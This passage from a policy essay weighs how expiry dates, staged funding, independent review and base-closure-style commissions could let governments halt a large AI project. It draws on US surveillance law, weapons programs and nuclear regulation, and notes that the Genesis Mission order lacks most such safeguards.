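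An expiry date ended Japan's Fifth Generation project, whose backers could not win a new decision to continue. The evidence from American surveillance laws is more mixed. Congress set expiry dates for Section 702, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, but renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Another surveillance power, Section 215, lapsed in March 2020, but by then the National Security Agency had shut down the phone-records program that had made it controversial. An expiry date seems to work best on programs that few officials still need, so it might not stop an AI project that agencies used every day.

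Funding in stages would let the government decide before each large training run whether to pay for it. Opponents of Clinch River won before the main construction work began, which supports deciding early. But officials often let programs continue when they review them. Under the Nunn-McCurdy law, a weapon program whose cost per unit rises far enough must end unless the defense secretary certifies that it is essential and meets other conditions. In July 2024 the Pentagon certified the Sentinel nuclear missile even though its expected cost had risen 81%, to about $141 billion. A rule like this would be stronger if someone outside the sponsoring department granted the exceptions.

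Outside review works only if the reviewers are independent. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it into two agencies in the mid-1970s, partly because critics thought promoting the industry weakened its regulation. Barnett suggests outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, and permanent inspectors inside AI companies, like those at American nuclear plants. Review can also help a program survive, as the independent study of the V-22 did. That risk may deter people who only want to end the project, but it is worth accepting to get a sound decision.

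The best evidence for giving someone independent of the sponsor authority to stop a project comes from US military bases, which have devoted local backers. Congress found bases so hard to close that it created independent commissions to draw up lists of closures. Once the president approved a list, it took effect unless Congress rejected it in full. The first four rounds, between 1988 and 1995, closed 97 major bases. The comparison is limited because the Pentagon itself wanted to close bases and the losses were spread over many districts, whereas an AI project would be a single program whose sponsor opposed closing it. Japan's nuclear regulator, whose demand for a new operator led to the closure of the Monju reactor, is closer to what an AI project would need.

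A later Congress could repeal any of these safeguards, but its members would have to do so in public unless the project was secret. The Genesis Mission has few of these safeguards. The order that created it sets no end date and requires no outside review. Each year the Energy Secretary must update the list of research challenges and report to the president on progress, partnerships and needs. The mission does depend on yearly appropriations, and a later president could revoke the order, though the laboratories would keep their computers and much of their staff.
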